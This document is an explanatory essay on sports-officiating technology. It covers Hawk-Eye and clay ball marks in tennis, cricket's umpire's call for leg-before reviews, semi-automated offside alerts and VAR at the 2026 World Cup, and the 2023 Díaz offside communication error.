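Officials also need to believe that others will accept their decision. The rules allowed both Tierney and Helwerth to act, but doing so carried a personal risk. If a ruling is wrong, an official who followed the system can put some of the blame on the system, while one who acted without a signal takes all of it. After the Villa Park match, Wilder said he felt sorry for Oliver. He would probably have been less sympathetic if Oliver had awarded Villa a goal without a signal and replays had shown that the ball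 never crossed the line.

A governing body can reduce that risk by stating in advance that a missing signal is not a ruling, and by supporting officials who act on what they saw. Tennis already had such a rule in 2025, but Helwerth had to apply it mid-game without knowing that the tracking was off.

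## When the measurement may be wrong: cricket's umpire's call and ball marks on clay

Every tracking system has a margin of error, which is why the closest reversals in baseball were open to doubt. Players still need a ruling when a ball lands within that margin, so the rules have to establish whether the official's call or the technology's stands.

In tennis, Hawk-Eye reports an average error of 3.6 mm, which Almog and colleagues compare with the ball's width of 67 mm. Some errors must be larger than this average. The company later claimed an average of 2.2 mm, according to The Mary Sue's *Hawk-Eye, The Line-Calling Sports Camera, Might Not Be As Accurate*. Replays show viewers a sharp animated ball mark beside a sharp line, without either figure.

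Collins and Evans worried in 2008 that such displays would lead viewers to overestimate how well technology can settle human disagreements. Collins later recalled, in a reader discussion on The Conversation, that they had first recommended error bars or fuzzy images. Paul Hawkins, who invented Hawk-Eye, told IEEE Spectrum that everybody in sport wanted uncertainty removed, and that nobody could engrave a trophy saying Roger Federer had won with 99.76% certainty.

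Hawkins is right that a ruling has to be definite, but a tournament, like baseball's league, could show the likely error and still let the ruling stand. Cricket does something similar when it reviews one kind of decision.

### How cricket reviews a leg-before decision

A cricket bowler tries to hit the wicket, three upright stumps with two small bails on top. If the ball hits it, the batter is normally out. To stop batters from blocking the wicket with their legs, the leg-before-wicket (lbw) rule makes a batter out if his body stops a ball that would have hit the wicket, subject to conditions about where the ball bounced and where it struck him. The umpire therefore has to judge where the ball would have gone.

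The International Cricket Council (ICC), the sport's governing body, sets out the review procedure in its *Playing Conditions* for the 2026 men's T20 World Cup. A batter given out, or a fielding captain whose appeal the umpire has turned down, has 15 seconds to request a review. A third umpire, watching replays in a separate room, first checks that the delivery was legal and that the ball did not touch the bat. The tracking system then reports where the ball bounced, where it hit the batter and whether it would have hit the wicket.

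The last of these is the least certain because the system has to extend the ball's path beyond the point where the batter stopped it, and a small error in direction grows with distance. If the cameras follow a ball for 40 cm after it bounces and the measurement of its sideways movement is off by 2 mm, the prediction will be about 12.5 mm off at a wicket another 250 cm away. The path before the bounce helps little because the ball changes direction when it lands.

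For this reason, the rules stop the system from turning "not out" into "out" when it would have to predict the ball's path over too long a distance. A "not out" decision stands if the ball hit the batter 300 cm or more from the stumps, or if it hit the batter between 250 and 300 cm from the stumps and had travelled less than 40 cm since bouncing. If the ball hit the batter without bouncing, the system may predict only its sideways line, and the umpire must judge how high it would have bounced.

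For other balls, the thresholds depend on what the umpire first decided. The table gives them for a batter who was genuinely trying to hit the ball.

| | To change "not out" to "out" | To change "out" to "not out" |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ball bounced | Its centre must not be on the leg side of the stumps | Its centre must be on the leg side of the stumps |
| Where it hit the batter | Its centre must be in line with the stumps | No part of it may be in line with the stumps |
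| Where it would have gone | Its centre must be inside the outline of the wicket | It must miss the wicket completely |

The leg side is the side behind the batter's legs as he stands sideways to the bowler. A fielding captain must satisfy every condition in the first column, while a batter needs only one in the second. (A batter who made no genuine attempt to hit the ball can also be out if it struck him on the other side of the stumps, known as the off side.)

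Between the two thresholds, the third umpire reports "umpire's call" and the original decision stands. For example, if a ball would have clipped a stump with only the outer quarter of its width, the batter is out only if the umpire originally gave him out. Each team may make two unsuccessful reviews in an innings, but a review that fails solely because of umpire's call does not count towards that limit.

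When the verdict is umpire's call, the crowd learns that the tracking was too close to reverse the decision, but not how likely the decision is to be right. The ICC forbids the third umpire from answering in likelihoods or probabilities. In other kinds of review, a third umpire who lacks a high degree of confidence must report that the replays are "inconclusive".

### Objections to umpire's call

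Virat Kohli, then India's captain, argued in 2021 that the batter should be out if the ball is projected to clip the stumps. When a ball actually hits the stumps, it doesn't matter how much of it hits. Many spectators also find umpire's call odd because two identical balls can produce opposite results, depending on what the umpire decided before the review.

The ICC's cricket committee, led by the former India captain Anil Kumble, considered the rule that year and kept it. Kumble said that the tracking involved prediction and that reviews existed to correct clear errors while leaving the umpire as the decision-maker. Cricket Times quotes him as saying that umpire's call made this possible, "which is why it is important it remains". The Hindu's *What changes has the ICC made* (2021) describes the rule as letting the umpire's decision stand when there is no conclusive evidence against it.

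Kumble answers Kohli's comparison fairly well. If a ball has hit the stumps, everyone can see the result, but the system can only predict that a blocked ball would have hit them. The complaint about identical balls also leaves out the umpires' judgements, which are evidence. If one umpire thought the ball would hit and another thought it would miss, the two cases are not quite the same.

However, the thresholds do not closely match the uncertainty. A men's cricket ball is about 72 mm wide, so umpire's call can uphold a "not out" decision when the ball would have overlapped an outer stump by up to 36 mm. This allowance is the same whether the system predicts the last 50 cm of the path or the last 240 cm. Umpire's call also applies to where the ball hit the batter, though the cameras can follow the ball up to that point.

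The rule also makes no allowance for error when the system predicts a narrow miss. If the ball is predicted to miss the stumps by 1 mm, an "out" decision is reversed, even though a prediction error of 1 mm would be unremarkable. The rule therefore favours the batter, because it protects a "not out" decision against a narrow predicted hit but not an "out" decision against a narrow predicted miss.

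The ICC has moved the thresholds several times. Under the Decision Review System (DRS), more than half the ball once had to hit a zone between the middles of the two outer stumps, according to *'Umpire's Call' overhaul for DRS*. The ICC later widened the zone to the outside edges of those stumps. In 2021 it raised the top of the zone from the bottom of the bails to the top (Muthu, 2021, *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS*). Since 2025 the zone has been the actual outline of the stumps and bails, according to the ICC.

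When the ICC raised the zone in 2021, it said it wanted the same margin for height as for width. That aim is reasonable but unrelated to how accurately the system predicts height. Because of the change, some batters were given out who would previously have survived on the same tracking data, so the ICC is accountable for that difference.

Another change in 2025 weakened the argument that umpire's call respects the umpire's judgement. When an umpire gives a batter out caught but a review shows that the ball hit only his leg and not the bat, the third umpire checks whether he was out lbw instead. The ICC's older *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)* treated the batter as not out for this second check. Wisden's *ICC playing conditions* reports that the default is now "out".

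The new default keeps the umpire's signal the same throughout the review, but it means a batter can be out lbw on umpire's call even though the umpire never ruled on whether the ball would have hit the wicket. The umpire's original opinion, that the ball had touched the bat, was wrong and is no evidence of where the ball would have gone.

### Photographs of ball marks

Professional tennis outside the French Open now treats the system's ruling on close balls as final and has no equivalent of umpire's call. This is easiest to accept on a hard court, where players have little to check the ruling against. On clay, every bounce leaves a mark, and for decades players who doubted a call could ask the chair umpire to come down and look at it.

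The men's tour required electronic line calling (ELC) at all its tournaments from 2025, including those on clay. That April in Stuttgart, Aryna Sabalenka, the women's world number one, photographed a mark with her phone to show a call was wrong. Tennis365's *Alexander Zverev makes big claim after on-court bust-up at Madrid Open* reports that Alexander Zverev did the same in Madrid about a week later.

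Zverev had lost the first set to Alejandro Davidovich Fokina. In the tenth game of the second, the system called one of his opponent's backhands in, but Zverev thought it had gone wide. According to Grez's *Alex Zverev given warning after using phone to take photo*, Zverev complained to the umpire, Mohamed Lahyani, of a "malfunction in the system" before photographing the ball mark. The Associated Press' *Zverev gets a warning for taking photo of ball mark* (2025) reports that Lahyani warned him for unsportsmanlike conduct. Zverev won the match and posted the picture on Instagram.

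The tours do not let an umpire overrule electronic line calling (ELC) because of a ball mark. This rule also applied to Elena Rybakina in Madrid in 2026, when the system called a serve by Zheng Qinwen in. Rybakina pointed to a mark outside the line and asked the umpire, Julie Kjendlie, to come and look. *No ELC at Roland Garros?* (2026) quotes Kjendlie's reply: "Now that we have ELC, that's what I have to go with."

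In the same tournament, Zverev stopped playing when a forehand by Terence Atmane seemed to land well beyond the baseline and no call came. He again asked for an inspection and was refused. He still supported ELC afterwards, saying it had worked almost perfectly at the previous clay tournaments and that something had been wrong with it in Madrid.

Marks can be unreliable because a clay court's loose, granular top layer makes them vary in shape and leaves their edges imprecise. Newswav's *Why does the French Open not have electronic line calling?* (2026) also notes that reading them is inherently somewhat inaccurate. An umpire may also choose the wrong mark, as Lahyani did when he awarded Fabio Fognini a point in Rome. Rybakina said there was no mark anywhere near the one the television graphic showed, which could mean that the system had misplaced the ball or that she was looking at a mark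 from another shot.

But a loose surface may also make the cameras less accurate. To calculate where a ball landed, a system needs to know the height of the ground. If the ball is coming down at 15 degrees and the clay is 2 mm lower than the software assumes, the ball will land about 7.5 mm further than predicted. That is twice Hawk-Eye's average error in tennis. If the tours want players to trust the system over the marks, they should publish measurements of its accuracy on clay, because a figure from a firmer surface may not apply.

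### Human officials at the French Open

The French Open is the only major tennis tournament that still uses line judges. They make the first call, and the chair umpire checks a doubtful mark at a player's request. Sky Sports reports that the tournament had 404 officials in 2025, 284 of them from French leagues. The French Tennis Federation wants to protect the system that trains officials, but its president said the tournament would keep line judges only as long as players agreed.

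Ball marks on clay do not always settle disputes either. In a 2009 semi-final, Fernando González sat on a mark and rubbed it out with his shorts after the umpire refused to change a call against him.

In the fifth set of the 2024 French Open final against Alexander Zverev, a line judge called Carlos Alcaraz's second serve out. The chair umpire came down and overruled the call, and Alcaraz went on to win the point and the title. Television tracking put the serve out by less than its margin of error of about 3 mm, so it did not prove the umpire wrong. Zverev could still fairly say that he might have won the point under electronic line calling (ELC).

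In 2026 Casper Ruud had a set point in the second-set tiebreak of his fourth-round match against João Fonseca. Fonseca hit a ball close to the line, the umpire ruled it in, and the television system showed it out. Fonseca won the set and the match. Reports differ on the original call. Associated Press (2026) says a spectator shouted that the ball was out and the umpire then checked the mark, while Tennis Majors' *The machine is not 100% reliable* (2026) says the umpire overruled an "out" call.

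The tournament director, Amélie Mauresmo, defended the use of human officials the next day, saying that the clay tournaments earlier that spring had shown the system was not completely reliable. When reporters asked whether it was less reliable than the human eye, she said she had no answer. Her argument depends on that comparison, because human officials are not completely reliable either. She kept line judges for 2026 and left the decision for 2027 open.

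Tennis Majors understood that the players would prefer a compromise in which tournaments use the same system and an umpire can overrule its call when the ball mark plainly contradicts it.

### When the human call adds evidence

Whether to defer to an official depends on how much the official's opinion adds to the measurement. In an invented example, a tracking system measures a tennis ball as 2 mm out. The system's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 4 mm, so they average about 3.2 mm in size. Before the measurement, the ball was as likely to be just in as just out.

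On this evidence alone, the ball is about 69% likely to be out. Now suppose that an umpire who is right 70% of the time on balls like this says it was in, and that the umpire's errors are independent of the system's. An umpire like this calls 30% of out balls "in", and 70% of in balls "in". The odds that the ball was out are therefore

(0.69 / 0.31) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 0.96,

which is a probability of about 49%. The umpire has turned a likely "out" into a toss-up. If the system had measured the ball 8 mm out, it would have been about 98% likely to be out before the umpire spoke and about 95% afterwards. With these figures, the umpire's opinion should prevail only when the ball is within about 2.1 mm of the line. An umpire who was right 90% of the time should prevail within about 5.1 mm.

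The illustration overstates the umpire's likely accuracy. Officials in the tennis study were right about 67% of the time on balls within 20 mm of a line, and they were probably much less accurate on balls within 2 mm. If the umpire were right only 55% of the time, the ball measured 2 mm out would still be about 65% likely to be out. The umpire's opinion also adds less information if the umpire has already heard the system's call, because the two judgments are then not independent. Tennis therefore loses little accuracy by following the system on close calls when the system is working normally.

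A mark on clay can give the umpire better evidence, but it is most useful when it is far from the line. If the system calls a ball in and the mark is 5 cm out, an error of a few millimetres cannot explain the difference. Either the tracking has failed badly or the umpire has chosen the wrong mark, and a video replay can often show which. If umpires could inspect marks only when the discrepancy was this large, they would catch failures without reopening every close call. Cricket does the reverse, letting the umpire's decision stand on close calls and overturning it when tracking shows that the ball was clearly hitting or missing the stumps.

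Cricket has more reason to defer to the umpire on close calls because its predictions are less certain. As a second example, suppose the error in the predicted path has a standard deviation of 20 mm and the umpire is again right 70% of the time, independently of the system. Each row below covers only one edge of the wicket.

| Predicted path | Umpire's decision | Chance of hitting, from tracking alone | Chance after adding the umpire's view | Ruling after review |
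|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps the stump by 35 mm | Not out | 96% | 91% | Not out |
| Overlaps the stump by 5 mm | Not out | 60% | 39% | Not out |
| Overlaps the stump by 5 mm | Out | 60% | 78% | Out |
| Misses the stump by 5 mm | Out | 40% | 61% | Not out |

When the overlap is 5 mm, umpire's call gives the ruling more likely to be correct whichever way the umpire decided, so the evidence justifies keeping the original decision. In the first row, umpire's call protects a "not out" that is probably wrong, and in the last row the rules reverse an "out" that is probably right. A larger prediction error would make the ruling in the first row easier to defend but the reversal in the last row harder to defend.

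The ICC can defend the first row without claiming that the umpire was probably right. It might want to reverse only obvious mistakes, preserve umpires' authority, or give batters the benefit of the doubt. These reasons concern the value of finality and how the game should treat batters, so they would still apply if the cameras were better. But saving time is not a good reason to keep the umpire's decision, because by then the players have stopped and the third umpire has seen the predicted path.

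## Offside alerts at the 2026 World Cup

At the 2026 men's World Cup, FIFA, football's world governing body, allowed no margin for narrow offsides, and officials cancelled goals because the tip of a boot was too far forward. Cricket, by contrast, lets the umpire's "not out" stand when tracking predicts only a narrow hit. A system of cameras and sensors did most of the measuring at the World Cup, but the referee still had the final say on every goal. After Iran lost a stoppage-time winner to such an offside, a legal scholar argued that the referee's authority had become a formality.

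### The referee's final decision

Law 5 of football's Laws of the Game gives the referee "full authority" to enforce the rules. The current text, in the FA's *Law 5 The Referee* (2026), makes the referee's decisions on facts connected with play final, including whether a team has scored. Competitions may use technology to help the referee judge offside, whether the ball has left the pitch, and anything the video assistant referee (VAR) may check. The law also frees match officials from liability for any loss their decisions cause.

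The VAR has the same status as the assistants on the touchlines. A VAR checks every possible goal, penalty and red card on video but can only recommend a review. The referee decides whether to hold one and makes the final decision. The officials must make an initial decision as if there were no VAR, except when they have missed a serious incident. The *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* from IFAB, the board that writes the Laws, explains that officials who waited for the video would become indecisive and struggle if the technology failed.

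The short list of reviewable incidents covers goals, penalties, red cards and mistaken identity, and IFAB lengthened it in 2026. IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026) lets a VAR intervene when a player is sent off because of a clearly incorrect second yellow card, or when the referee has carded a player for an opponent's offence. Competitions may also let VARs correct a clearly wrong corner kick if they can do so without delaying the restart. The World Cup, which began on 11 June, adopted these VAR changes before the new Laws took general effect on 1 July, according to Associated Press' *VAR’s scope widens to include corners and second yellow cards* (2026).

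A VAR can check offside only when it affects one of the reviewable incidents, such as a goal or a penalty. If an assistant referee wrongly flags an attacker in midfield and the referee stops play, nobody can review the decision.

### Judgement calls and factual ones

A VAR may recommend a change only for a "clear and obvious error" or a "serious missed incident". The referee normally watches replays on a pitchside monitor for judgement calls, such as the force of a tackle, but relies on the VAR's report for factual decisions, such as where a player was standing. The protocol also allows the referee to use the monitor for a factual decision if it would help to "sell" an important ruling to the players.

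VARs are expected to give referees considerable leeway in judgement calls. The Premier League (2026) tells its officials to let the "referee's call" stand unless the VAR considers it a clear and obvious error. Pierluigi Collina, FIFA's head of referees, also expects a VAR to adapt to the referee's own standard and tolerate strong contact if the referee has been allowing it (Karanasios, Upreti and Iannacci, 2026, *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing*). Two similar tackles in different matches can therefore produce different rulings without either VAR having made a mistake.

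The protocol applies the "clear and obvious" test to offside as well, but officials at the World Cup treated any measured offside as a clear error, however small. Davies (2026), in *World Cup VAR review*, a running commentary for ESPN by a former Premier League referee, contrasts this with the Premier League, which uses thicker lines and a 5 cm tolerance. Late in Colombia's match against Portugal on 27 June, an assistant flagged a goal by Davinson Sánchez for offside, and the system confirmed that the front of his right boot was just over the line. Davies thought that hardly any true fan would want such a goal disallowed, but that the law required it.

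### How the system measures offside

An attacker in the opponents' half is in an offside position if, when a team-mate plays the ball, part of his body is closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. Players' arms don't count. Being in that position is an offence only if he then becomes involved in play. To determine whether an attacker was in an offside position, the officiating system must measure where every relevant player was and exactly when the team-mate touched the ball.

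Before the tournament, FIFA scanned all 1,248 players, which took about a second each. During a match, 16 cameras around the stadium tracked the players, and the system combined their positions with the scans to build three-dimensional figures. FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026) reports an output of more than 150 million data points a match.

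A sensor inside the ball helped determine when a pass was made. If an attacker and a defender are running in opposite directions at 5 metres a second each, the gap between them changes by 10 cm every hundredth of a second, so even a tiny timing error could reverse the ruling.

The sensor could also detect touches that nobody had seen, which changed when the system measured the players' positions. The officials on the pitch ruled a Sweden scorer offside against Tunisia, but the goal was given because the sensor detected a faint touch by Alexander Isak. PBS's *What to know about new rules and technology* describes how Croatia lost a late equaliser against Portugal because of another touch the sensor detected.

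The system sent an audio alert to the officials on the pitch if an attacker was more than 10 cm offside, so that the assistant could raise the flag at once. If the margin was smaller, the assistant had to judge it unaided, and the VAR checked the decision if it led to a goal or another reviewable incident. Some of these checks took a long time. When Iran's Mehdi Taremi scored against Belgium on 21 June, several players were close together, and Davies explains that the review includes a manual check in such cases. The VAR eventually found that Taremi's backside had been offside.

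The direct alert was new to the World Cup. In 2022 the system alerted only the VAR, who then told the referee. FIFA wanted quicker flags partly for safety, because assistants had been letting attacks continue after an offside so that the VAR could check any goal. In May 2025 the Nottingham Forest striker Taiwo Awoniyi collided with a goalpost during one of these delays, and doctors placed him in an induced coma. TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* (2026) cites his injury as the kind that faster flags should prevent.

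### What the assistant could still decide

Assistant referees still decided when to raise the flag. Complete Sports, citing the BBC, reports that they could keep it down if they suspected a malfunction, although FIFA said it had built in several safeguards against errors. The system had trouble with players who were on the ground or bunched together.

The alerts also did not determine whether a player in an offside position had interfered with play. An attacker who never touches the ball can still commit an offence, for example by blocking the goalkeeper's view. FIFA gave VARs a reconstruction of the scene from the goalkeeper's position to help them assess such cases, but a person had to decide whether the obstruction mattered.

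As at Villa Park and Wimbledon, silence was ambiguous. If an assistant heard no alert, the attacker might have been onside, or offside by less than 10 cm, or the system might have failed. Assistants therefore still had to watch the line, and they still made mistakes. On 19 June, one flagged Alex Freeman of the United States for offside after he scored against Australia. Replays showed that Freeman was onside, and the referee awarded the goal. Davies did not think the decision was particularly difficult and was surprised to see the flag. He does not mention an alert, so the mistake may have been entirely the assistant's.

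A false alert could do more damage than a missing one. If the system misses an offside and the attacker scores, the VAR can cancel the goal. But if a false alert leads the assistant to flag and the referee to stop play, the attack ends and the VAR cannot restore it. An assistant who doubts an alert while a player is clear on goal therefore has good reason to delay the flag, which the protocol allows in that situation.

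### Iran's goal against Egypt

Iran and Egypt were drawing 1–1 in Seattle on 26 June when Shoja Khalilzadeh scored for Iran in the 93rd minute. The goal would have put Iran second in the group and into the knockout stage for the first time. The referee, Szymon Marciniak, disallowed it for offside after a review by the VAR, Tomasz Kwiatkowski. The draw left Egypt second and Iran depending on other results.

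The ruling confused people because an Egyptian defender, Yasser Ibrahim, was plainly between Khalilzadeh and the goal. Normally the goalkeeper is the last opponent and a defender is the second-last, so one defender nearer the goal than the attacker is enough to keep him onside. But Egypt's goalkeeper, Mostafa Shobeir, had come out further from the goal line than Khalilzadeh, so Ibrahim was the last opponent. Fox Sports' *Why Iran’s Late Goal Against Egypt Was Ruled Out For Offside* (2026) identifies the second-last as Hamza Abdelkarim, and Khalilzadeh was nearer the goal line than him.

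Davies considered the ruling correct and the check straightforward, but part of the check may have needed judgement. beIN Sports' *Egypt 1-1 Iran* describes Shobeir botching a clearance just before the goal. An attacker's earlier offside position stops counting once an opponent deliberately plays the ball, but still counts after a save or a deflection. If Shobeir's touch came after the Iranian pass on which the VAR measured the offside, the officials had to judge whether it was a deliberate play, a save or a deflection, because they could not measure that with cameras.

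The new alert probably played no part. Davies lists the decision as a "VAR Overturn", which means the officials on the pitch had first allowed the goal. According to an Agence France-Presse photo caption in The Peninsula's *Iran have certain World Cup last-32 place snatched away* (2026), Marciniak overturned the goal after a VAR review. If an alert had sounded and the assistant had acted on it, the original decision would have been offside and the VAR would only have confirmed it.

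The simplest explanation is that the margin was too small to trigger an alert, though the alert may have failed, or the assistant may have heard it and kept the flag down. beIN Sports reports that only part of Khalilzadeh's boot was offside, but neither it nor Davies gives a distance. If the margin was too small, the ruling would have gone from the system to the VAR and then to the referee, much as in 2022.

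### Anisi's argument

The law professor Mohammad Saleh Anisi (2026), in *Algorithmic Refereeing at the 2026 World Cup*, uses Iran's goal to argue that football's rules no longer describe who makes these decisions. He accepts that the offside system is more accurate than any human eye. His argument has three premises:

1. The Laws leave the final decision with the referee and allow technology only to assist.
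2. An alert that goes straight to the referee, together with an animation that a huge audience sees, makes overriding the system so costly that the referee can't really do it.
3. Real authority has therefore moved to a system that has no will of its own and cannot answer for its decisions.

He concludes that nobody can be held accountable for such a ruling, which would be a responsibility gap like the one Matthias described. He would allow this technology only if referees have real power to override it, an identified person is accountable for every match-deciding call, and outsiders can check the system for bias.

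Anisi gets some details of the system wrong. He says the alert goes to the referee's earpiece, but under IFAB's definition of the technology it goes to the assistant referees. In its announcement, FIFA refers more loosely to "match officials on the pitch" but then explains that assistants can flag at once. The referee may hear the alert too, but the assistant has to act on it. Anisi also describes the system as having ten-centimetre precision, but ten centimetres is the distance at which it sends an alert, not its measurement error.

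His first premise is true, although his main evidence for it is weaker than he thinks. He relies on the sentence in Law 5 about technology assisting the referee, which he dates to the 2025/26 edition and reads as a commitment to human authority. IFAB lists that sentence as an addition for 2026/27 and says it was meant to stop match officials from using technology unofficially. The VAR protocol is better evidence, because it allows only the referee to take the final decision. But Law 5 also allows the referee to base that decision solely on what the VAR reports.

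The premise also matters less for offside than for fouls. A referee has some discretion in deciding whether a tackle was reckless, but is more like Hart's scorer when deciding whether a boot was beyond a defender. Marciniak lost no legitimate freedom if an accurate measurement left him with only one correct answer. Referees need the power to reject a measurement when they have reason to think it is wrong, but this is narrower than the general power to override that Anisi wants to protect.

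### Whether officials can afford to disagree

Anisi's second premise, that the public animation puts pressure on the referee, fits the Iran match badly. He also complains that no stadium screen fully explained the ruling, and Marciniak did not have to override an alert in front of the crowd. His team had allowed the goal, and the VAR then gave him information that he could not check with his own eyes.

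The premise is more plausible as a claim about what officials expect to happen. FIFA often published an animation even when the VAR had not intervened, as it did after an assistant flagged Canada's Tani Oluwaseyi offside against Bosnia-Herzegovina. An assistant who ignores an alert knows that millions of people may soon see an animation proving him wrong. But he can wait for the VAR to check any goal that follows, so he can doubt the system without publicly contradicting it. Anisi cites a 2025 study in which German football officials' view of whether technology had succeeded depended on keeping their autonomy. The study is evidence that officials value autonomy, but it doesn't show how they respond to an alert.

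The clearest evidence of pressure comes from judgement calls. After a VAR sends a referee to the monitor, the referee is free to keep the original decision. Davies's commentary includes several such cases from this World Cup:

| Match | First decision | After the monitor | Davies's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico v South Africa | No red card for a hand to the face | Red card | Harsh, but refusing would have been "very brave" |
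| United States v Paraguay | Yellow card for Tim Ream | Card given to Miguel Almirón for diving | Correct change |
| France v Senegal | No penalty | No penalty | The referee should have changed it |
| DR Congo v Uzbekistan | Goal | Goal disallowed for a foul | The VAR should not have intervened |

Davies thought two of the three referees who changed their decisions had given in to a doubtful recommendation. He thought the pictures shown to the referee in the DR Congo match made it very difficult for that referee to let the goal stand. The VAR chooses the angle and speed of the replay. The referee can ask for others, but even an independent-minded referee begins with the evidence that persuaded the VAR.

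Alireza Faghani, the referee who refused, told the crowd that the attacker, Kylian Mbappé, had initiated the contact. Davies called this a poor explanation and warned that Faghani might not get further matches at the tournament because of it. Faghani refereed Colombia against Portugal eleven days later, so disagreeing with the VAR did not stop him from getting another match.

Davies chose only four incidents, and people were arguing about them, so one refusal in four is not a reliable estimate of how often referees keep their first decision. Referees should change most of the decisions they review, because VARs are supposed to recommend a review only when the first decision was probably a clear error. Even a complete count would therefore not establish whether referees were deferring too much.

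Two invented leagues show why the rate is a poor measure of how well referees judge reviews. In each league, VARs send referees to the monitor 100 times. In the first, the original decision was wrong in 95 cases, and the referees change exactly those 95. In the second, it was wrong in 70 cases, and the referees change all 70 but also 25 of the 30 decisions that were right. Both leagues report that referees change their minds 95% of the time, although referees in the first get every review right and those in the second give way almost every time, even when their original decision was correct.

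In general, if p is the share of reviewed decisions that were wrong, a is the chance that a referee changes a wrong decision, and b is the chance that a referee changes a right one, the reported rate is

pa + (1 − p)b.

The rate b measures excessive deference, and it is 0% in the first league and 83% in the second. A league could estimate b by asking former referees to judge the original incidents without telling them what the VAR recommended or what the referee finally decided. The former referees would disagree about some fouls, but their verdicts would be far more informative than the raw rate.

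Even a high value of b would not prove automation bias. At the monitor, referees are responding to a human colleague and a video, so they may be deferring to the VAR's opinion. They also usually don't use the monitor for offside, so the rate would be almost no evidence of how officials treat the offside system. A direct test would need a record of false alerts and of how often assistants flagged offside after them.

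### Who answers for the measurement

The third premise is the weakest. Anisi is right that software can't explain itself or act in bad faith, but people chose the thresholds, as they did for baseball's strike zone. FIFA set the alert at 10 cm, after using 50 cm in earlier trials, and chose to have no tolerance for closer calls. Tabesh (2026) argues more generally, in *The World Cup’s VAR fights are a preview of every company’s AI*, that technology moves subjectivity into rules, thresholds and governance rather than removing it.

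FIFA can defend these choices. A 5 cm tolerance might have let Sánchez's goal for Colombia stand, but the same dispute would then arise over players who were 5.1 cm offside. A lower alert threshold would catch more offsides immediately but leave less room for measurement error, so more onside players might lose a promising attack to a false alert. Reasonable people can disagree with both choices, but FIFA is clearly responsible for them. Likewise, IFAB is responsible for the offside law, so Iran could ask it why the tip of a boot counts.

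Marciniak and Kwiatkowski were also identifiable, so Anisi's demand for an accountable person was at least partly met. They could explain why they relied on the system, but not how it had calculated the players' positions. Iran's coach, Amir Ghalenoei, did not blame them, although officials had disallowed three of Iran's goals after video reviews during the tournament. He lamented his team's bad luck but said "Technology is justice" (Newsday, 2026). His reaction counts against Anisi's suggestion that Iran could not meaningfully accept the ruling, though one coach's reaction doesn't settle whether the process was legitimate.

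Anisi has a better case, however, on whether those who can answer for a decision actually do. In their 1–1 draw with Qatar on 13 June, Switzerland took the lead from a penalty after Qatar's goalkeeper fouled Remo Freuler. Many viewers thought Freuler had been offside, but no animation appeared. The television pundit Gary Neville complained that FIFA was keeping the evidence from the public. More than four hours later, FIFA blamed "a brief technical outage" for the missing graphic and released two still images with lines that the VAR had used. BBC News' *Was this offside?* (2026) called the images unconvincing.

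FIFA said the outage had not affected the VAR's work. But according to Davies, the offside system failed at the key moment and the VAR had to draw the lines himself. If so, the officials lost the system's more accurate measurement as well as the picture of it, and FIFA's statement did not make this clear. Drawing the lines was a sensible fallback, and the ruling may have been right. FIFA could have said during the match that the VAR was drawing them himself, and shown them at once.

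Anisi also argues that neither FIFA nor IFAB has disclosed the system in a form that outsiders can audit. Publishing the software might help experts, but players and supporters would learn more from independent tests of the system's typical error, especially when bodies overlap. FIFA could then show why it considered a toe's width enough to disallow a goal.

None of this would have restored Iran's goal. Under the VAR protocol, a malfunction or a wrong VAR decision does not normally invalidate a match, and sports tribunals rarely reopen a referee's ruling.

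## Recording and reviewing a disputed call

In a Premier League match on 30 September 2023, the video officials correctly judged that Liverpool's Luis Díaz was onside but left the offside call against him in place. Díaz had put the ball in Tottenham's net in the 34th minute, with the score at 0–0, and the assistant referee had flagged him. The VAR, Darren England, checked the replay but mistakenly thought the on-field officials had given the goal. He told the referee, Simon Hooper, "Check complete", meaning that the goal should stand. Hooper took it to mean that Díaz was offside, and play restarted with a free kick to Tottenham, who won 2–1.

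Liverpool asked for the recording of the officials' conversation, and PGMOL, the referees' body, released it three days after the match. PGMOL's written account, in the Premier League's *PGMOL release VAR audio from Spurs v Liverpool*, rules out a measurement error. The video team had correctly identified the moment of the pass and put a line on the boot of the right defender, Cristian Romero. Díaz was so clearly onside that they did not need to draw a second line for him.

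### What the recording revealed

The misunderstanding began with an ambiguous phrase. In a transcript in Adom Online's *Liverpool v Spurs VAR*, a republished BBC article, England says he was "just checking the offside". This could have referred to a goal the officials had given or one they had disallowed, and nobody stated the decision in full.

The replay operator, who controls the pictures for the VAR, noticed the mistake first. The operator pointed out that the on-field decision had been offside and asked England whether he was happy with it. The assistant VAR, Dan Cook, then told England it was wrong. A member of PGMOL's operations staff sent word to delay the game, but England replied several times that he couldn't do anything because play had restarted.

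IFAB's protocol supports him. After a restart, the referee may hold a review only for mistaken identity or certain sending-off offences, such as violent conduct. The rule seems harsh in this case because England had finished his check and only needed to correct a message, but an exception for corrected messages would need a time limit. Without one, a goal could be restored after several minutes of further play. Howard Webb, PGMOL's refereeing chief, expected IFAB to look at the question, but the protocol still bars such a review.

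The recording did not settle when the video team noticed the mistake or when Hooper learned of it. PGMOL wrote that the team queried the decision "after a few seconds", CBS Sports' *'Can't do anything'* (2023) counted 12 seconds before the team noticed the mistake, and Webb thought about 20 had passed. In Sky Sports' *Match Officials*, Webb insists that neither Hooper nor any other official at the ground knew until the match was over, but Sky Sports had earlier reported that Hooper learned at half-time. The transcript attributes a "Yeah" in the middle of the video team's exchange to the fourth official, who works beside the pitch. If that label is right, he could hear at least part of the exchange, though he may not have understood what was wrong.

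PGMOL blamed England's mistake on a "lapse of concentration", which does not explain why it happened. Webb added that England had been trying to be quick because people often criticise VARs for being slow. PGMOL and the Football Association agreed to review the policy on letting officials take matches outside their FIFA and UEFA appointments. In its statement, PGMOL did not say whether outside work had affected England or Cook.

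### The new wording

PGMOL promised to remind video officials that accuracy matters more than speed, to write a new communication protocol, and to make the VAR confirm the result with the assistant VAR before announcing it. According to a Press Association report in The 42, the new protocol took effect immediately.

In the Premier League's *Match Officials Mic'd Up Pt 2*, Webb said that the referee first tells the VAR the on-field decision, and the VAR acknowledges it. After the check, the VAR now adds "Goal confirmed" or "Offside confirmed" to "Check complete".

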